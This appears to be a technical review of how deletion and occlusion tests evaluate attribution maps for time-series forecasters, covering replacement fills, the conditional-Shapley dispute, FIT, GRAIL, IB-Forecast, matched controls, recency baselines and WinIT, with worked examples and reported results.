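Block resampling builds the replacement from stretches of the series itself, by drawing blocks at random or exchanging their positions. Here "absent" means that the values no longer belong to a particular time. Exchanging two blocks of equal length within one window leaves its mean and standard deviation unchanged, which avoids the problem with instance normalization. But an exchange changes the input in two places. Swapping days 2 and 8 moves the shop's forecast by −0.4, which combines −0.7 from day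 2 and +0.3 from day 8. Block length also matters, because blocks of a few hours would destroy a daily cycle, while exchanging two similar weeks might change very little.

*Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (2021) introduces TIME, a permutation-based method for sequence models in general. For each variable, TIME reports its overall importance, the most important time window, and whether the order of the values in that window matters. Testing the order separately would be useful for a forecasting model, which might rely on last week's average but not on which day was busiest. However, TIME describes a model's behaviour across a dataset, and an individual forecast could depend on other values.

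### Filling a gap from the rest of the window

A conditional fill instead uses a generative model to replace the region with values that fit the rest of the window. "Absent" then means that nobody recorded the region but everything around it is known, so the test removes only the information that can't be inferred from the rest of the window.

For day 2, a generator given sales of 100 on Monday and 104 on Wednesday might produce 101, 102 and 103. These fills barely change the forecast:

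| Fill for day 2 | Values | Average change | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal average | 101.5 | −0.35 | 0.35 |
| Other Tuesdays | 88, 95, 101, 108, 115.5 | −0.35 | 5.81 |
| Generated from days 1 and 3 | 101, 102, 103 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

Day 2 has a weight of 0.7 in every row. Replacing it with generated values makes it look unimportant because the neighbouring days are almost enough to infer its original value.

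A simple model of a smooth series shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the correlation between two values falls by the same factor ρ with every time step between them, and the values follow a normal distribution with variance s². If both neighbours of a missing value are known, its remaining variance is

s² (1 − ρ²) / (1 + ρ²).

With ρ = 0.95, this variance is about 5% of s². The typical difference between the real value and a generated one is then about 23% of what it would be if the replacement came from an unrelated window, and in a linear forecaster the measured effect shrinks to the same fraction. The effect shrinks less when the replaced region is longer. In the middle of a region of 23 values, where the nearest known values are 12 steps away, the typical difference is 74% of what an unrelated window would give.

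An unconditional fill, such as the sales of a random Tuesday, ignores the rest of the window. It therefore doesn't restore what the neighbouring values reveal about the original, but it can produce a combination that never occurs. Sales of 100, 115.5 and 104 on consecutive days may be unlikely for this shop, and a neural forecaster could respond to the spike as well as to the loss of the original value. A large effect under an unconditional fill therefore does not show that the forecaster normally relies on the region. The forecaster may also use a region even when a conditional fill has little effect, because that fill can restore much of the lost information from the neighbours.

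Running both tests helps separate these cases. If replacing a region changes the forecast a lot under both fills, the model uses information in that region that the other inputs do not supply. If only the unconditional fill has a large effect, other inputs may carry the same information, or the break in the sequence may have caused the change. Extending the replaced region to include its neighbours can help distinguish the two explanations, because fewer of the remaining inputs then carry the redundant information.

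### The dispute over conditional replacement

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that unconditional replacement is the right way to measure an input's effect on a model's output. The theory behind the SHAP software defines an absent input by a conditional average, but the software approximates this with an unconditional average because the conditional one is hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation correct and the theory wrong, so they think it is a mistake to try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional average more accurately.

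In one example, two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, which is ½ above its average. Conditional Shapley values assign ¼ to each input, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. Unconditional Shapley values assign ½ to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

In the same example, conditional fills can make both deletion and retention tests misleading. If an analyst deletes x₁, a good generator restores it from x₂ and the output does not change, so the only input the model uses seems unnecessary. If the analyst keeps only x₂, the generator again restores x₁ and the output stays the same, so an input the model ignores seems sufficient.

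To justify their choice, Janzing and colleagues distinguish the real quantities from the numbers that enter the model. The real quantities may influence one another, but changing a number inside the computer has no effect on the other numbers. If T is the set of inputs fixed at their actual values and T̄ is the rest, the average output under this intervention is

E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_T̄)],

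where the inputs in T̄ come from their own joint distribution, regardless of x_T. The word "joint" matters for time series. The replaced inputs keep their usual relations to one another and lose only their relation to the inputs that stay. Copying a whole block from a randomly chosen window does exactly this. Restricting the donors to the same weekday or season is already a mild form of conditioning.

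*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) takes the opposing view (the "data manifold" is the set of inputs that can realistically occur). It argues that splicing values from different examples is justified only if the inputs are independent, which neighbouring values in a time series almost never are. It reports that explanations based on spliced data are often incorrect and can hide a model's implicit dependence on sensitive features. For instance, a lending model might receive both ethnicity and postcode but use only the postcode. Unconditional replacement gives ethnicity no credit, while conditional replacement gives it some if postcodes reveal ethnicity, a link that matters to someone checking for discrimination.

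The two sides partly want to measure different things. Unconditional replacement shows which inputs the model's formula uses, and conditional replacement shows which information reaches the output by any route. In the earlier forecaster βx₂ + γ(x₂ − 2x₁), x₂ always equals 2x₁ in real data, so a conditional fill for x₁ restores its exact value and leaves the forecast unchanged for any γ. Replacing the actual x₁ = 10 with 12 from another window changes the forecast by −4γ. This change matters if a sensor is faulty but not for routine forecasts.

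A deletion test measures how a fixed model responds to changed inputs, and Janzing and colleagues have the better argument for that purpose. But their argument only establishes which average to compute. A neural network's response to an impossible sequence may still be meaningless, so the objection to splicing remains a good reason to check how unrealistic the altered windows are.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third approach, which sets an input to its value and counts both its direct effect on the prediction and its indirect effects through other inputs that change as a result. If a power cut stopped Saturday's sales, some customers might come on Sunday instead, and their purchases would count as part of the effect of Saturday's sales. This approach requires a causal model of the series. Time order helps, since Sunday's sales cannot affect Saturday's, but it does not rule out a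 common cause such as the weather.

### FIT, an early conditional method for time series

Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, introduced Feature Importance in Time (FIT), which uses conditional fills to explain models that update a prediction as each observation arrives. They tested it on recurrent networks that classify, not on forecasters of future values. FIT starts from the change in the predicted distribution between time t − 1 and time t, and measures how much of that change a chosen set S of variables accounts for:

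I(S, t) = KL(p(y | X₀:ₜ) ‖ p(y | X₀:ₜ₋₁)) − KL(p(y | X₀:ₜ) ‖ p(y | X₀:ₜ₋₁, x_S,ₜ)).

The KL divergence here measures how far the second distribution is from the first. If the variables in S explain the whole change, the second term is zero and the score is as high as possible. If they explain none of it, the two terms are equal and the score is zero. A negative score means that observing only the variables in S moves the prediction further from its final value.

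To compute the second term, FIT needs a prediction based on the past and S but not on the other new observations. It gets one in three steps:

1. A recurrent generator, trained on the same series as the classifier but without the labels, predicts a normal distribution for all variables at time t from their past values.
2. FIT conditions that distribution on the actual values of S and draws many samples of the remaining variables.
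3. It runs the classifier on each completed input and averages the predictions.

Tonekaboni and colleagues compared FIT with two forms of occlusion that ignore the context. One fills an input with uniform random values, and the other with values drawn from the same variable elsewhere in the data. On synthetic series with known important points, they measured how well each method separated those points from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance:

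| Synthetic data | FIT | Values drawn from the data | Uniform values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 0.968 | 0.942 | 0.943 |
| State | 0.798 | 0.554 | 0.538 |
| Switch-feature | 0.720 | 0.590 | 0.509 |

In the Spike data, a label changes when one of three independent variables first spikes. Both forms of occlusion identified the spike nearly as well as FIT, and both scored higher than FIT on a second measure, which penalizes false highlights more heavily. FIT did much better on the other two datasets, where a hidden state determines which variable matters. But in these datasets a point counts as important only when the state changes, and FIT's formula measures changes in the prediction. The results therefore don't show how much of FIT's advantage came from the conditional fill.

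The evidence from hospital records was mixed. For a model predicting deaths in intensive care, deleting each patient's 50 highest-scored observations reduced the model's accuracy score by 0.133 when FIT was used for scoring, 0.095 when scoring used uniform replacement values, and 0.068 when it used values drawn from the data. For a model predicting treatments, the reduction was 0.050 with FIT, 0.058 with uniform values and 0.072 with a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values. Tonekaboni and colleagues replaced each deleted observation with the previous measurement, so the deletion test did not use FIT's generator.

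FIT can also credit an input that the model ignores, an error that Janzing and colleagues warn about. Suppose a model uses only variable 1, and variable 2 is an exact copy of it. Given the new value of variable 2, FIT's generator fills in the same value for variable 1. The prediction then matches the one made from all the new values, so variable 2 gets the maximum score.

FIT scores an observation by its immediate effect on the prediction, but with a long lookback window, a value from last Tuesday may matter only when the forecaster predicts next Tuesday. Adapting FIT to such a forecaster would therefore take more than replacing class probabilities with forecasts. Tonekaboni and colleagues say that capturing delayed effects would require a generator that covers several time steps and a measure of change with suitable delays.

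### FUD, a diffusion method for images

Zeros have a particular drawback in images, where they mean black. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes black cats from white ones. Blacking out part of a black cat might make the classifier more confident instead of less. The paper's alternative, FUD, keeps the highlighted pixels and fills in the rest with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a realistic image in small steps. All the paper's experiments are on images, so they are not evidence about forecasters.

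FUD also addresses a weakness of ordinary generative fills. Given a cat's ears, a good image generator will probably draw the rest of a cat. The classifier may then recognize a cat because of the generated body, even if the ears alone would not have been enough. To prevent this, FUD subtracts the gradient of the classifier's own log probability for the original class at each step:

direction = ∇ log P(x) − ∇ log P(y | x).

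The first term makes the image more realistic, and the second moves it away from class y. FUD restores the highlighted pixels after every step. It adds the second term only after roughly 5% of the steps, when the image has begun to look realistic, because the classifier's gradients are mostly uninformative while the image is still noise.

This correction biases the background against the prediction rather than just keeping it neutral, because it weights fills in proportion to P(x)/P(y | x). Of two equally realistic backgrounds, one with a class probability of 0.1 is nine times as likely to be chosen as one with 0.9. The highlighted region must therefore preserve the prediction against an opposing background, which is a stricter condition than preserving it against a typical one. Zhu and colleagues report that FUD's evaluations of attribution methods differ significantly from those of earlier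 tests and are more reliable, but any such difference combines the effects of realistic fills and this bias.

The problem carries over to forecasting, because a generator that restores last week's pattern around a highlighted hour may also restore the forecast. The solution is harder to transfer because a forecasting model predicts no class to steer the replacement values away from, so an analyst would have to decide which changes in the forecast count as new evidence. Steering the values away from the original forecast would also make them depend on the model, so two models would be tested with different replacements.

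### GRAIL and why conditioning changed nothing

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) compared conditional and unconditional replacement and found no difference in the scores of whole regions. GRAIL explains time-series classifiers, not forecasters. It divides a series into named regions, such as the waves of a heartbeat, and describes each one by features such as level, trend, scale and peak. To remove a feature, GRAIL draws a new value for it and generates a new version of the region. Unconditional replacement draws the value from the feature's overall distribution, while conditional replacement takes the remaining features into account.

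The region scores from the two versions agreed to about 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error. They agreed even in the heart recordings, where the strongest correlations between features reached 0.41 to 0.49, compared with 0.155 in the synthetic data. This counts against the explanation Menadjiev and colleagues first suspected, that conditioning made no difference because the features were nearly independent. The scores of individual features did differ between the versions, by up to 3.3% of the total attribution.

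GRAIL gives a region the same total score under conditional and unconditional replacement. It computes scores as Owen values, a two-level form of Shapley values that divides credit among regions first and then among the features within each region. A region's total depends only on the model's outputs with the whole region present and with the whole region absent. When the whole region is absent, none of its own features remain to condition on, so both methods draw from the same distribution. Suppose a region has two features, and the model's output is 0 with both absent and 5 with both present. Restoring the first feature alone might give 3 under unconditional replacement and 4 under conditional replacement. In that order, the two features get credits of 3 and 2 under unconditional replacement and 4 and 1 under conditional replacement, but the region's total is 5 both times.

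This result is weak evidence in the wider dispute, because GRAIL's conditional draws use only features of the same region, while the information that matters most is in the neighbouring regions. Both versions also generate a region's shape from eight samples on either side, so even the unconditional version depends partly on its surroundings. A fill based on the whole window could still give different region scores.

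A second comparison in the same paper shows that the choice of fill can reverse a ranking of methods. Menadjiev and colleagues measured faithfulness as the rank correlation between the importance attributed to a region and the classifier's response when that region was removed. They tested two ways of removing regions, using GRAIL's generator and splicing in other values.

| Dataset | GRAIL: generated / spliced | Integrated Gradients: generated / spliced |
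|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.872 / −0.184 | −0.288 / 0.568 |
| Heartbeats | 0.828 / 0.374 | 0.518 / 0.426 |
| Engine sensor (FordA) | 0.864 / 0.048 | 0.077 / 0.311 |

On all three datasets, GRAIL scored higher than Integrated Gradients with generated removal and lower with spliced removal. With generated removal, GRAIL scored best on five of six datasets, and a version of GRAIL that finds its own regions scored best on the sixth. With spliced removal, neither version scored best on any dataset. Each dataset had only 20 to 100 series, but reversals this large make it hard to call one method more faithful without saying how the removed region was filled.

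Realistic-looking fills can also misrepresent which values were plausible. Menadjiev and colleagues checked whether real values fell evenly across the quantiles of the generator's predictions. On a scale where 0 means perfect agreement, the largest deviations were between 0.23 and 0.40, so the generator's predicted uncertainty was badly wrong. Agreement was also poor in some of the cases where GRAIL scored highest for faithfulness. If a generator's range is too narrow, every fill will stay close to its central prediction and the test may understate the region's effect. An analyst should therefore hide known stretches of real series and check that the generated range contains the hidden values as often as predicted.

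### IB-Forecast and its matched-budget test

*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (Zheng et al., July 2026) introduces IB-Forecast, a forecaster that masks parts of its own input by replacing them with their usual seasonal values. The model normalizes each window and subtracts a learned seasonal profile Q, such as the average daily load curve. It then divides each channel's deviations from that profile into patches of 12 time steps. A small transformer selects which patches to keep, and the part of the network that makes the forecast receives zeros in place of the others. Finally, the model adds the seasonal profile back and restores the original level and scale.

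Closing a patch therefore sets its values to μ + σQ, where μ and σ are the window's mean and standard deviation, so the model treats the patch as exactly typical for the time of day. The map of open patches explains how the forecast responds to deviations, but not the seasonal profile, level or scale, which Zheng and colleagues disclose separately. Closed patches can also influence the forecast indirectly, because the transformer reads every patch before selecting which ones to open.

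Their test scores a map by its comprehensiveness minus its sufficiency error and adds three rules:

- Every attribution method may highlight only as many values in a window as IB-Forecast's own mask opened there.
- The test freezes μ and σ at their original values, so deletions do not rescale the rest of the window.
- Deleted values become either the seasonal value μ + σQ or the window mean, according to what counts as absent in the model.

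The first rule matters because highlighting more of the window makes a high score easier to get. When Zheng and colleagues removed the training term that limits the number of open patches, the mask opened every patch and received a perfect but meaningless score of 1.0.

The test covered 1,024 windows from each dataset, each with 96 past steps and 96 forecast steps. The masks selected 13.9% of the input on the hourly transformer data (ETTh1), 16.8% on the 15-minute version (ETTm1) and 20.4% on weather data. The first six rows below give results for explanations of IB-Forecast, and the last three give results for other forecasters' built-in attributions.

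| Attribution | ETTh1: comprehensiveness | ETTh1: sufficiency error | ETTh1: score | ETTm1: score | Weather: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast's mask | 1.019 | 0.069 | 0.950 | 0.923 | 0.848 |
| Occlusion | 0.991 | 0.171 | 0.820 | 0.637 | 0.703 |
| TIMING | 0.939 | 0.279 | 0.660 | 0.555 | 0.771 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.922 | 0.356 | 0.567 | 0.547 | 0.768 |
| Dynamask | 0.730 | 0.420 | 0.310 | 0.216 | 0.389 |
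| Random | 0.261 | 0.943 | −0.682 | −0.547 | −0.591 |
| DLinear | 0.588 | 0.201 | 0.387 | 0.521 | 0.838 |
| PatchDecomp | 0.186 | 0.398 | −0.211 | −0.165 | 0.408 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 0.798 | 2.276 | −1.478 | −0.347 | 0.420 |

A score of zero is well above chance. In a model without interactions, a random 13.9% of the values would on average account for 13.9% of the total change and leave out 86.1%, for a score of −0.72. The random ranking scored −0.682 on ETTh1, so Integrated Gradients, at 0.567, did far better than chance. The Temporal Fusion Transformer did worse than chance on the same dataset. Keeping only the values it ranked highest changed its forecast more than twice as much as replacing the whole window.

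A faithful attribution can get a low score. DLinear splits the window into a trend and a remainder and applies a linear formula to each, so its weights give an exact attribution, but its score ranged from 0.387 on ETTh1 to 0.838 on the weather data. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the influence on its forecasts is spread across the full window. Suppose ten inputs each account for a tenth of the change in a forecast. A perfect map limited to highlighting two of them scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If two inputs each account for 45%, a perfect map scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The score therefore depends on how much a model concentrates on a few inputs, as well as on whether the map finds them. It can be used to compare several maps of one model, but a difference in score between two models may not show which has the more faithful map.

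An experiment with IB-Forecast supports this. Removing the seasonal profile increased the model's squared forecasting error on ETTh1 by about 10% but raised its score from 0.959 to 0.999. The mask also opened 24.2% of the input instead of 13.6%.

PatchDecomp may also score low because a patch can contribute a lot to the forecast and still contribute almost as much after its values are replaced with typical ones. PatchDecomp computes its forecast as an exact sum of patch contributions, while a deletion test measures how much the forecast changes when patches are replaced. The listed contributions can therefore be arithmetically correct and still score badly.

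The replacement rule may also favour IB-Forecast's mask. Zheng and colleagues state that the architecture and the metric define an absent input in the same way. When the test keeps the open patches and sets all the others to their seasonal values, it removes deviations that the model had already replaced with zeros. If the same patches open again, the forecast cannot change and the sufficiency error is exactly 0. If the test instead deletes the open patches and the others stay closed, the forecast is the same as if every patch had been replaced, and comprehensiveness is exactly 1. The design therefore guarantees a perfect score unless the transformer opens different patches in the altered window. Such changes presumably explain why the actual score was 0.950.

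The other methods also had a harder task on this model. Its open-or-closed decisions block gradients, so Zheng and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients and TIMING on a smoothed version. Occlusion ran on the original model and replaced whole patches of the same length as the model's own, which may help explain its strong results on ETTh1 and ETTm1. Zheng and colleagues did make some allowances for the other methods, letting Dynamask optimize its masks with the test's own replacement values and reporting TIMING's best scores from three settings.

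The high scores confirm that IB-Forecast's mask describes how the model handles deviations from the seasonal pattern. They don't show that seasonal values are the best replacement for other forecasters, or that the mask would outperform other methods with different replacement values. Repeating the comparison with blocks copied from other days would test this, because those blocks contain real deviations, so a closed patch could affect which other patches open. Zheng and colleagues also ran a synthetic benchmark with known answers, which needs no replacement values.

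## Comparing the highlighted region with matched control regions

Most deletion tests use randomly chosen time steps as their control. But highlighted regions are often recent, continuous or unusually variable, so deleting them can change the forecast more than deleting random steps does, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the attribution map.

### Why a random mask is easy to beat

Most forecasters rely heavily on recent values. *$t_0$* (2026) presents t0-alpha, a time-series foundation model, and measures how its error changes when it receives only the last 64 points of each series. The error rose by 42% on hourly series but by only 3.7% on daily and less frequent series. It fell by 22% on COVID-19 deaths, because the early pandemic was a poor basis for predicting what followed. *Recency Biased Causal Attention for Time-series Forecasting* (Hegazy, Mahoney and Erichson, 2025) builds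 a preference for recent values into the network by making attention weights decay with distance, which improved forecasts.

A map that marks the last 10 steps of every 512-step window, whatever the model or data, contains no information about the forecaster. It will still probably beat a random mask on any forecaster that depends on recent values, because 10 random steps include, on average, only 0.2 of those last 10.

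Masking a continuous block also affects a forecaster differently from masking the same number of scattered points. *$t_0$* compares the two on 12 forecasting tasks with three foundation models. The figures below are each model's error divided by its error on the complete history, so 1.12 means a 12% increase.

| Share of history masked | t0-alpha: scattered / blocks | Chronos-2: scattered / blocks | TiRex: scattered / blocks |
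|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.12 / 1.03 | 1.07 / 1.03 | 1.11 / 1.02 |
| 50% | 1.31 / 1.28 | 1.18 / 1.11 | 1.32 / 1.17 |
| 75% | 1.56 / 1.42 | 1.27 / 1.22 | 1.50 / 1.36 |

Scattered gaps did more damage than blocks in every case, which the researchers had not expected. They attribute this to scattered gaps touching every patch of time steps, while blocks leave most patches complete. In this experiment, the models received the masked points as missing, not as made-up values. In other tasks, blocks can do more damage because they remove the neighbours from which a model could infer a missing value, as *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) notes about reconstructing hidden values. A scattered control for a highlighted block could therefore be either too damaging or too mild. *TS-Fault* (2026), a benchmark of forecasters' responses to faulty data, also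 argues that robustness depends on how a fault unfolds across time and variables, not only on its intensity.

Volatile stretches also have an advantage in this comparison, because replacing them with a constant changes their values more. For the forecaster that averages all eight days, replacing the two weekend days with the window mean raises the forecast by 4.41, while replacing days 3 and 4 lowers it by 1.72.

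### Drawing matched controls

A matched control region shares these properties with the highlighted region but has low attribution scores. One way to draw such controls is as follows:

1. Record the highlighted region's channel, the number and length of its blocks, the gaps between them, and their distance from the forecast origin (the last observed time step).
2. Find every other position in the same channel and window where a region of this shape fits without overlapping the highlighted one. Keep those with low attribution scores at a similar distance from the origin.
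3. Apply the same replacement rule to each candidate and measure the numerical change, for example as the root-mean-square difference between the old and new values.
4. Keep the candidates whose numerical change is close to that of the highlighted region, say within 20%.
5. Run the forecaster on each altered window and compare the changes at every horizon step.

Closely matched control regions are scarce. Suppose an attribution map of hourly electricity demand highlights one block, from 49 to 54 hours before the forecast. Shifting the block by up to a day in either direction gives 38 positions that do not overlap it, before the analyst rules any out based on attribution scores or numerical change. At most eight of these can be chosen without overlapping one another. Matching the time of day as well would leave at most two controls, one a day earlier and one a day later.

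The position of a region's edges can also matter. When Menadjiev and colleagues used their method to find regions in heart recordings, its faithfulness score was 0.34, and adjusting the boundaries raised it to 0.73. They attribute the improvement to the boundaries' positions, not the number of regions. A control that starts halfway through a daily peak is a poor match for a highlighted region that covers the whole peak.

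Matching the control regions on numerical change alters what the test measures. An unmatched test measures which stretch moved this forecast most, so a volatile stretch may rightly rank first, while a matched test measures which stretch the forecaster is more sensitive to. In the averaging example, the weekend days have a larger effect than the controls in the unmatched comparison and an equal effect in the matched one. It makes sense to report both results, and to measure the change after normalization if the forecaster rescales its windows.

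When a map highlights the last few hours of a channel, that channel contains no equally recent region to use as a control. The same hours in another channel can help test whether the highlighted channel matters, but not whether those hours matter. To test the hours, an analyst can compare windows where the last six hours have high attribution with windows where they have low attribution. If the attributions are correct, replacing those hours should have a larger effect in the high-attribution windows. This comparison keeps the position the same, but the two groups still need similar volatility and similar points in the daily cycle.

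### A recency-only baseline

A recency-only ranking orders time steps from last to first. It needs no access to the model and takes almost no compute, so every deletion test of a forecaster should include it. It is especially important for maps such as those of Li and colleagues, whose random and bottom-ranked controls could not rule out recency as the explanation. *READ* (2026), a study of attribution in video models, includes a comparable control called Centre. Like the study's random control, Centre does not depend on the model's weights or the class being explained.

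For the shop's original forecaster, which uses only days 2 and 8, a correct map easily beats the recency baseline. The map ranks day 2 first, and replacing that day's value with the window mean changes the forecast by −3.76. The recency ranking puts day 8 first, and the same replacement there changes the forecast by only −1.31. Day 2 comes seventh in the recency ranking.

A slightly better rule of thumb would rank the last day first and the same weekday of the previous week second. These are the two days the shop's forecaster uses, so even a perfect map would do little or no better. A map that ties with the baseline can still be correct, but the test gives no evidence that it found anything a person could not have guessed without looking at the model.

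A recency baseline is easiest to beat when the forecast depends on something old. *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) includes such a task, in which forecasters predict a household's electricity use minute by minute through a scheduled power outage. The history covers up to 2,048,000 minutes, or nearly four years, and contains only one earlier outage. If an attribution map highlighted that outage, and replacing it changed the forecast more than replacing matched stretches of similar age did, recency could not explain the result.

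### Attention and recency in an influenza forecaster

*Modalities Should Talk to Each Other* (Hashemi, Hooshmand and Razzaghi, 2026) uses random and low-ranked controls to test the attention of a model that forecasts influenza-like illness in the United States. The model forecasts the next 12 weeks from 36 weeks of history, with 14 numerical values and a short text for each week. One attention step lets the text influence the numbers, and another lets the numbers influence the text.

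For each test window and direction, they masked the most-attended weeks, random weeks or the least-attended weeks, and measured how much the squared error rose. These are the results for three masked weeks. Cohen's d is an average difference divided by its standard deviation.

| Attention direction | Most attended | Random | Least attended | p-value | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical→Text | 0.0352 | 0.0199 | 0.0171 | 0.0126 | 0.243 |
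| Text→Numerical | 1.4436 | 0.1665 | 0.0025 | 2.06 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.411 |

The unmasked model's error averaged 1.12 across ten training runs. Masking the three most-attended weeks therefore more than doubled the error in the Text→Numerical direction but raised it by about 3% in the other direction. The order in the table held for every masking budget from 1 to 12 weeks, and the differences grew with the budget.

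The Text→Numerical effect is about 41 times the Numerical→Text effect, but Hashemi and colleagues warn that recency may explain part of it. The most-attended weeks in that direction were overwhelmingly the latest ones, and recent information helps most forecasters whether or not the model attends to it. They add that the attention might still be right, because weekly surveillance reports describe the current state of an epidemic and the latest ones may be the most informative. They conclude that their data cannot separate the two explanations, and that doing so would require masking that varies recency and attention independently, probably with a larger and more varied dataset. They also acknowledge that the masked inputs were unlike the training data.

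The random control does little to resolve this. Three weeks chosen at random from 36 include, on average, a twelfth of any given set of three. If only the three most-attended weeks mattered, and their effects added up, random masking would raise the error by 1.4436/12 = 0.12. The observed rise was 0.17, so much of it may come from random masks that happened to hit those weeks. The result is good evidence that the model depends strongly on a few weeks, but masking the latest three weeks in every window might have raised the error almost as much as masking the three most-attended weeks.

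The architecture also gives the last week a special role, because the network computes its forecast from its internal representation of that week. This representation contains the week's inputs and information from earlier weeks. Masking the last week may therefore disturb the forecast more than masking an equally informative earlier week.

It is also unclear which stream the masks removed. The paper's equations define Text→Numerical as the text drawing on the numbers, but its ablation study describes it as the numbers drawing on the text. The appendix discusses the result as if the masks removed text. If they did, the 1.44 rise in error is surprisingly large, because a version of the model trained without any text had an error of 1.085, against 1.032 for the full model, in one training run each. Part of the rise probably occurs because the network was never trained with such gaps in its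 input.

The obvious addition to this experiment would be ranking the weeks by recency alone. This ranking would agree with attention in most windows, so the informative weeks are those where the two disagree. Masking only those weeks, as Hashemi and colleagues masked the top three, would show whether attention contributes anything beyond a preference for the latest reports.

### Redundant inputs and joint masking

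A highlighted region can also do no better than its controls even though the forecaster uses it, because another part of the window can take its place. Suppose the shop's model forecasts the larger of day 2's and day 8's sales, which were 102 and 101. The forecast is 102. With the window mean of 96.625 as the replacement value, the effects are:

| Days replaced | New forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|
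| Day 2 | 101 | −1 |
| Day 8 | 102 | 0 |
| Days 2 and 8 | 96.625 | −5.375 |

Replacing day 8 alone has no more effect than replacing a day the model never uses. Replacing day 2 alone lowers the forecast by only 1 unit, because day 8 is still present. Replacing both days lowers it by 5.375 units, which is 4.375 more than the sum of the two individual effects.

Seasonal series contain many such substitutes. Suppose a forecaster predicts electricity demand at 6 p.m. as the median of the last seven 6 p.m. values, which are 50, 51, 52, 53, 54, 55 and 56 megawatts. Setting one of them to zero lowers the forecast by at most 1 megawatt, but setting all seven to zero lowers it by 53. A map that highlighted any one of these evenings would therefore fail a deletion test.

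Older stretches may also be interchangeable because any typical one can help the model identify what kind of series it has received. Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?*, argue that a forecaster trained on many series uses its input for this purpose as well as to predict the next values from recent ones. They gave two foundation models, Moirai2 and TimerXL, the latest 24 steps joined to an older stretch, leaving out the two weeks in between. On most of the four datasets, lengthening the older stretch reduced the error much as lengthening an ordinary continuous window did.

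They also trained small networks on 1,000 simulated series in which each value depended directly on only the previous two. A network trained on a single series needed only those two values to come close to the best possible error, whereas one trained on all the series needed a much longer window. Older values can therefore affect a forecast by helping to identify the series, even if they don't directly influence its future. Deleting one old stretch may barely change the forecast if others identify the series just as well.

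Evidence from energy forecasting also suggests that repeated cycles are useful. *FETS Benchmark* (2026) reports that the errors of Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 kept falling until the window reached about 2,000 steps, roughly three weeks of 15-minute data. That result does not show which of the repeated days each model used.

Joint masking replaces several regions at once to find regions that can substitute for one another. To test whether a forecaster relies on the evening peak, an analyst could mask 6 p.m. on every day of the window and compare the effect with that of masking another hour on every day. The control blocks are equal in number, equally spaced and nearly as recent, and masking them introduces the same artificial daily pattern.

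Testing every combination is impractical because a window of 336 values has 56,280 pairs, before counting larger groups. Masking whole blocks, like those that Kim and Park score, reduces the number. The analyst can also mask the highlighted region first and then test each remaining region with that mask in place. In the shop example, replacing day 8 does not change the forecast in the original window but changes it by −4.375 once day 2 is missing, which identifies day 8 as the substitute. The controls must go through the same search. Otherwise, the analyst compares a pair chosen for its large effect with pairs chosen at random.

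A joint effect larger than the sum of the individual effects shows that the regions interact in this model with these replacement values. It does not prove that they contain the same information, because masking more of the window also makes the input less like the training data, which alone can change the forecast disproportionately. A joint effect also does not show which region the model relied on in the original forecast. The shop's forecast equals day 2's sales, but the joint effect comes from masking both days. A small joint effect is also inconclusive, because a third region that can substitute for these two may remain unmasked.

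### Delayed effects and WinIT

Neighbouring values are another source of redundancy, because a deleted value can often be inferred from the values that follow it. In *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2023) address this with Windowed Feature Importance in Time (WinIT). They developed WinIT for recurrent classifiers that update their prediction at every step, so their results are not direct evidence about forecasters.

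To score a variable at time a for the prediction at a later time b, WinIT removes the variable from a to b and measures the change in the prediction. It then removes the variable only from a + 1 to b and subtracts that smaller removal's effect:

I(a, b) = i(a to b) − i(a + 1 to b),

where i is the size of the change in the predicted probabilities. A generator fills the gap using only values from before it, so later values cannot reveal what is missing. WinIT then averages the scores over a window of later predictions, which allows it to credit an input whose effect comes after a delay.

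Leung and colleagues tested attribution methods on synthetic series in which a spike changes the correct label, either immediately or two steps later. They scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 means the method always ranks the spike first. The score for FIT, which measures only immediate effects, fell from 0.803 without the delay to 0.002 with it. The score for occlusion with replacement values drawn from the data fell from 0.944 to 0.005. WinIT scored 1.000 without the delay and 0.996 with it, but it needed a window of at least three steps to detect the delayed effect. An analyst who expects effects to appear after a week therefore needs a window longer than a week.

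For a forecaster, the prediction time b would become a horizon step, and the removed stretch would run from a to the end of the lookback window. In the shop's model that forecasts the larger of two days, this version detects the effect that single deletions miss. Replacing days 2 to 8 changes the forecast by 5.375, and replacing days 3 to 8 changes it by 0. Day 2 therefore scores 5.375, while day 8 scores 0.

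The split depends on the order of the days, however. If the two days' sales were swapped, so that day 8 had the larger value, day 8 would score 1 and day 2 would score 4.375. The earlier of two substitutes gets most of the credit because WinIT has already removed the later one when it scores the earlier one. Removing one variable at a time also leaves any copies of it in other channels, and removing values from a onwards leaves earlier seasonal cycles in place.

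The same paper shows how a masking rule can favour older or more recent highlights. For a classifier that predicts deaths in intensive care, the researchers removed the 50 highest-scored observations from each patient's record. Under a rule called END, they replaced each of these observations, and every later value of the same variable, with the value just before that observation. In the shop's window, this rule would overwrite seven values if the map highlighted day 2 but only one if it highlighted day 8. Integrated Gradients tended to highlight recent observations, and masking the observations it highlighted under END reduced the classifier's accuracy score by only 0.020, compared with 0.099 for WinIT.

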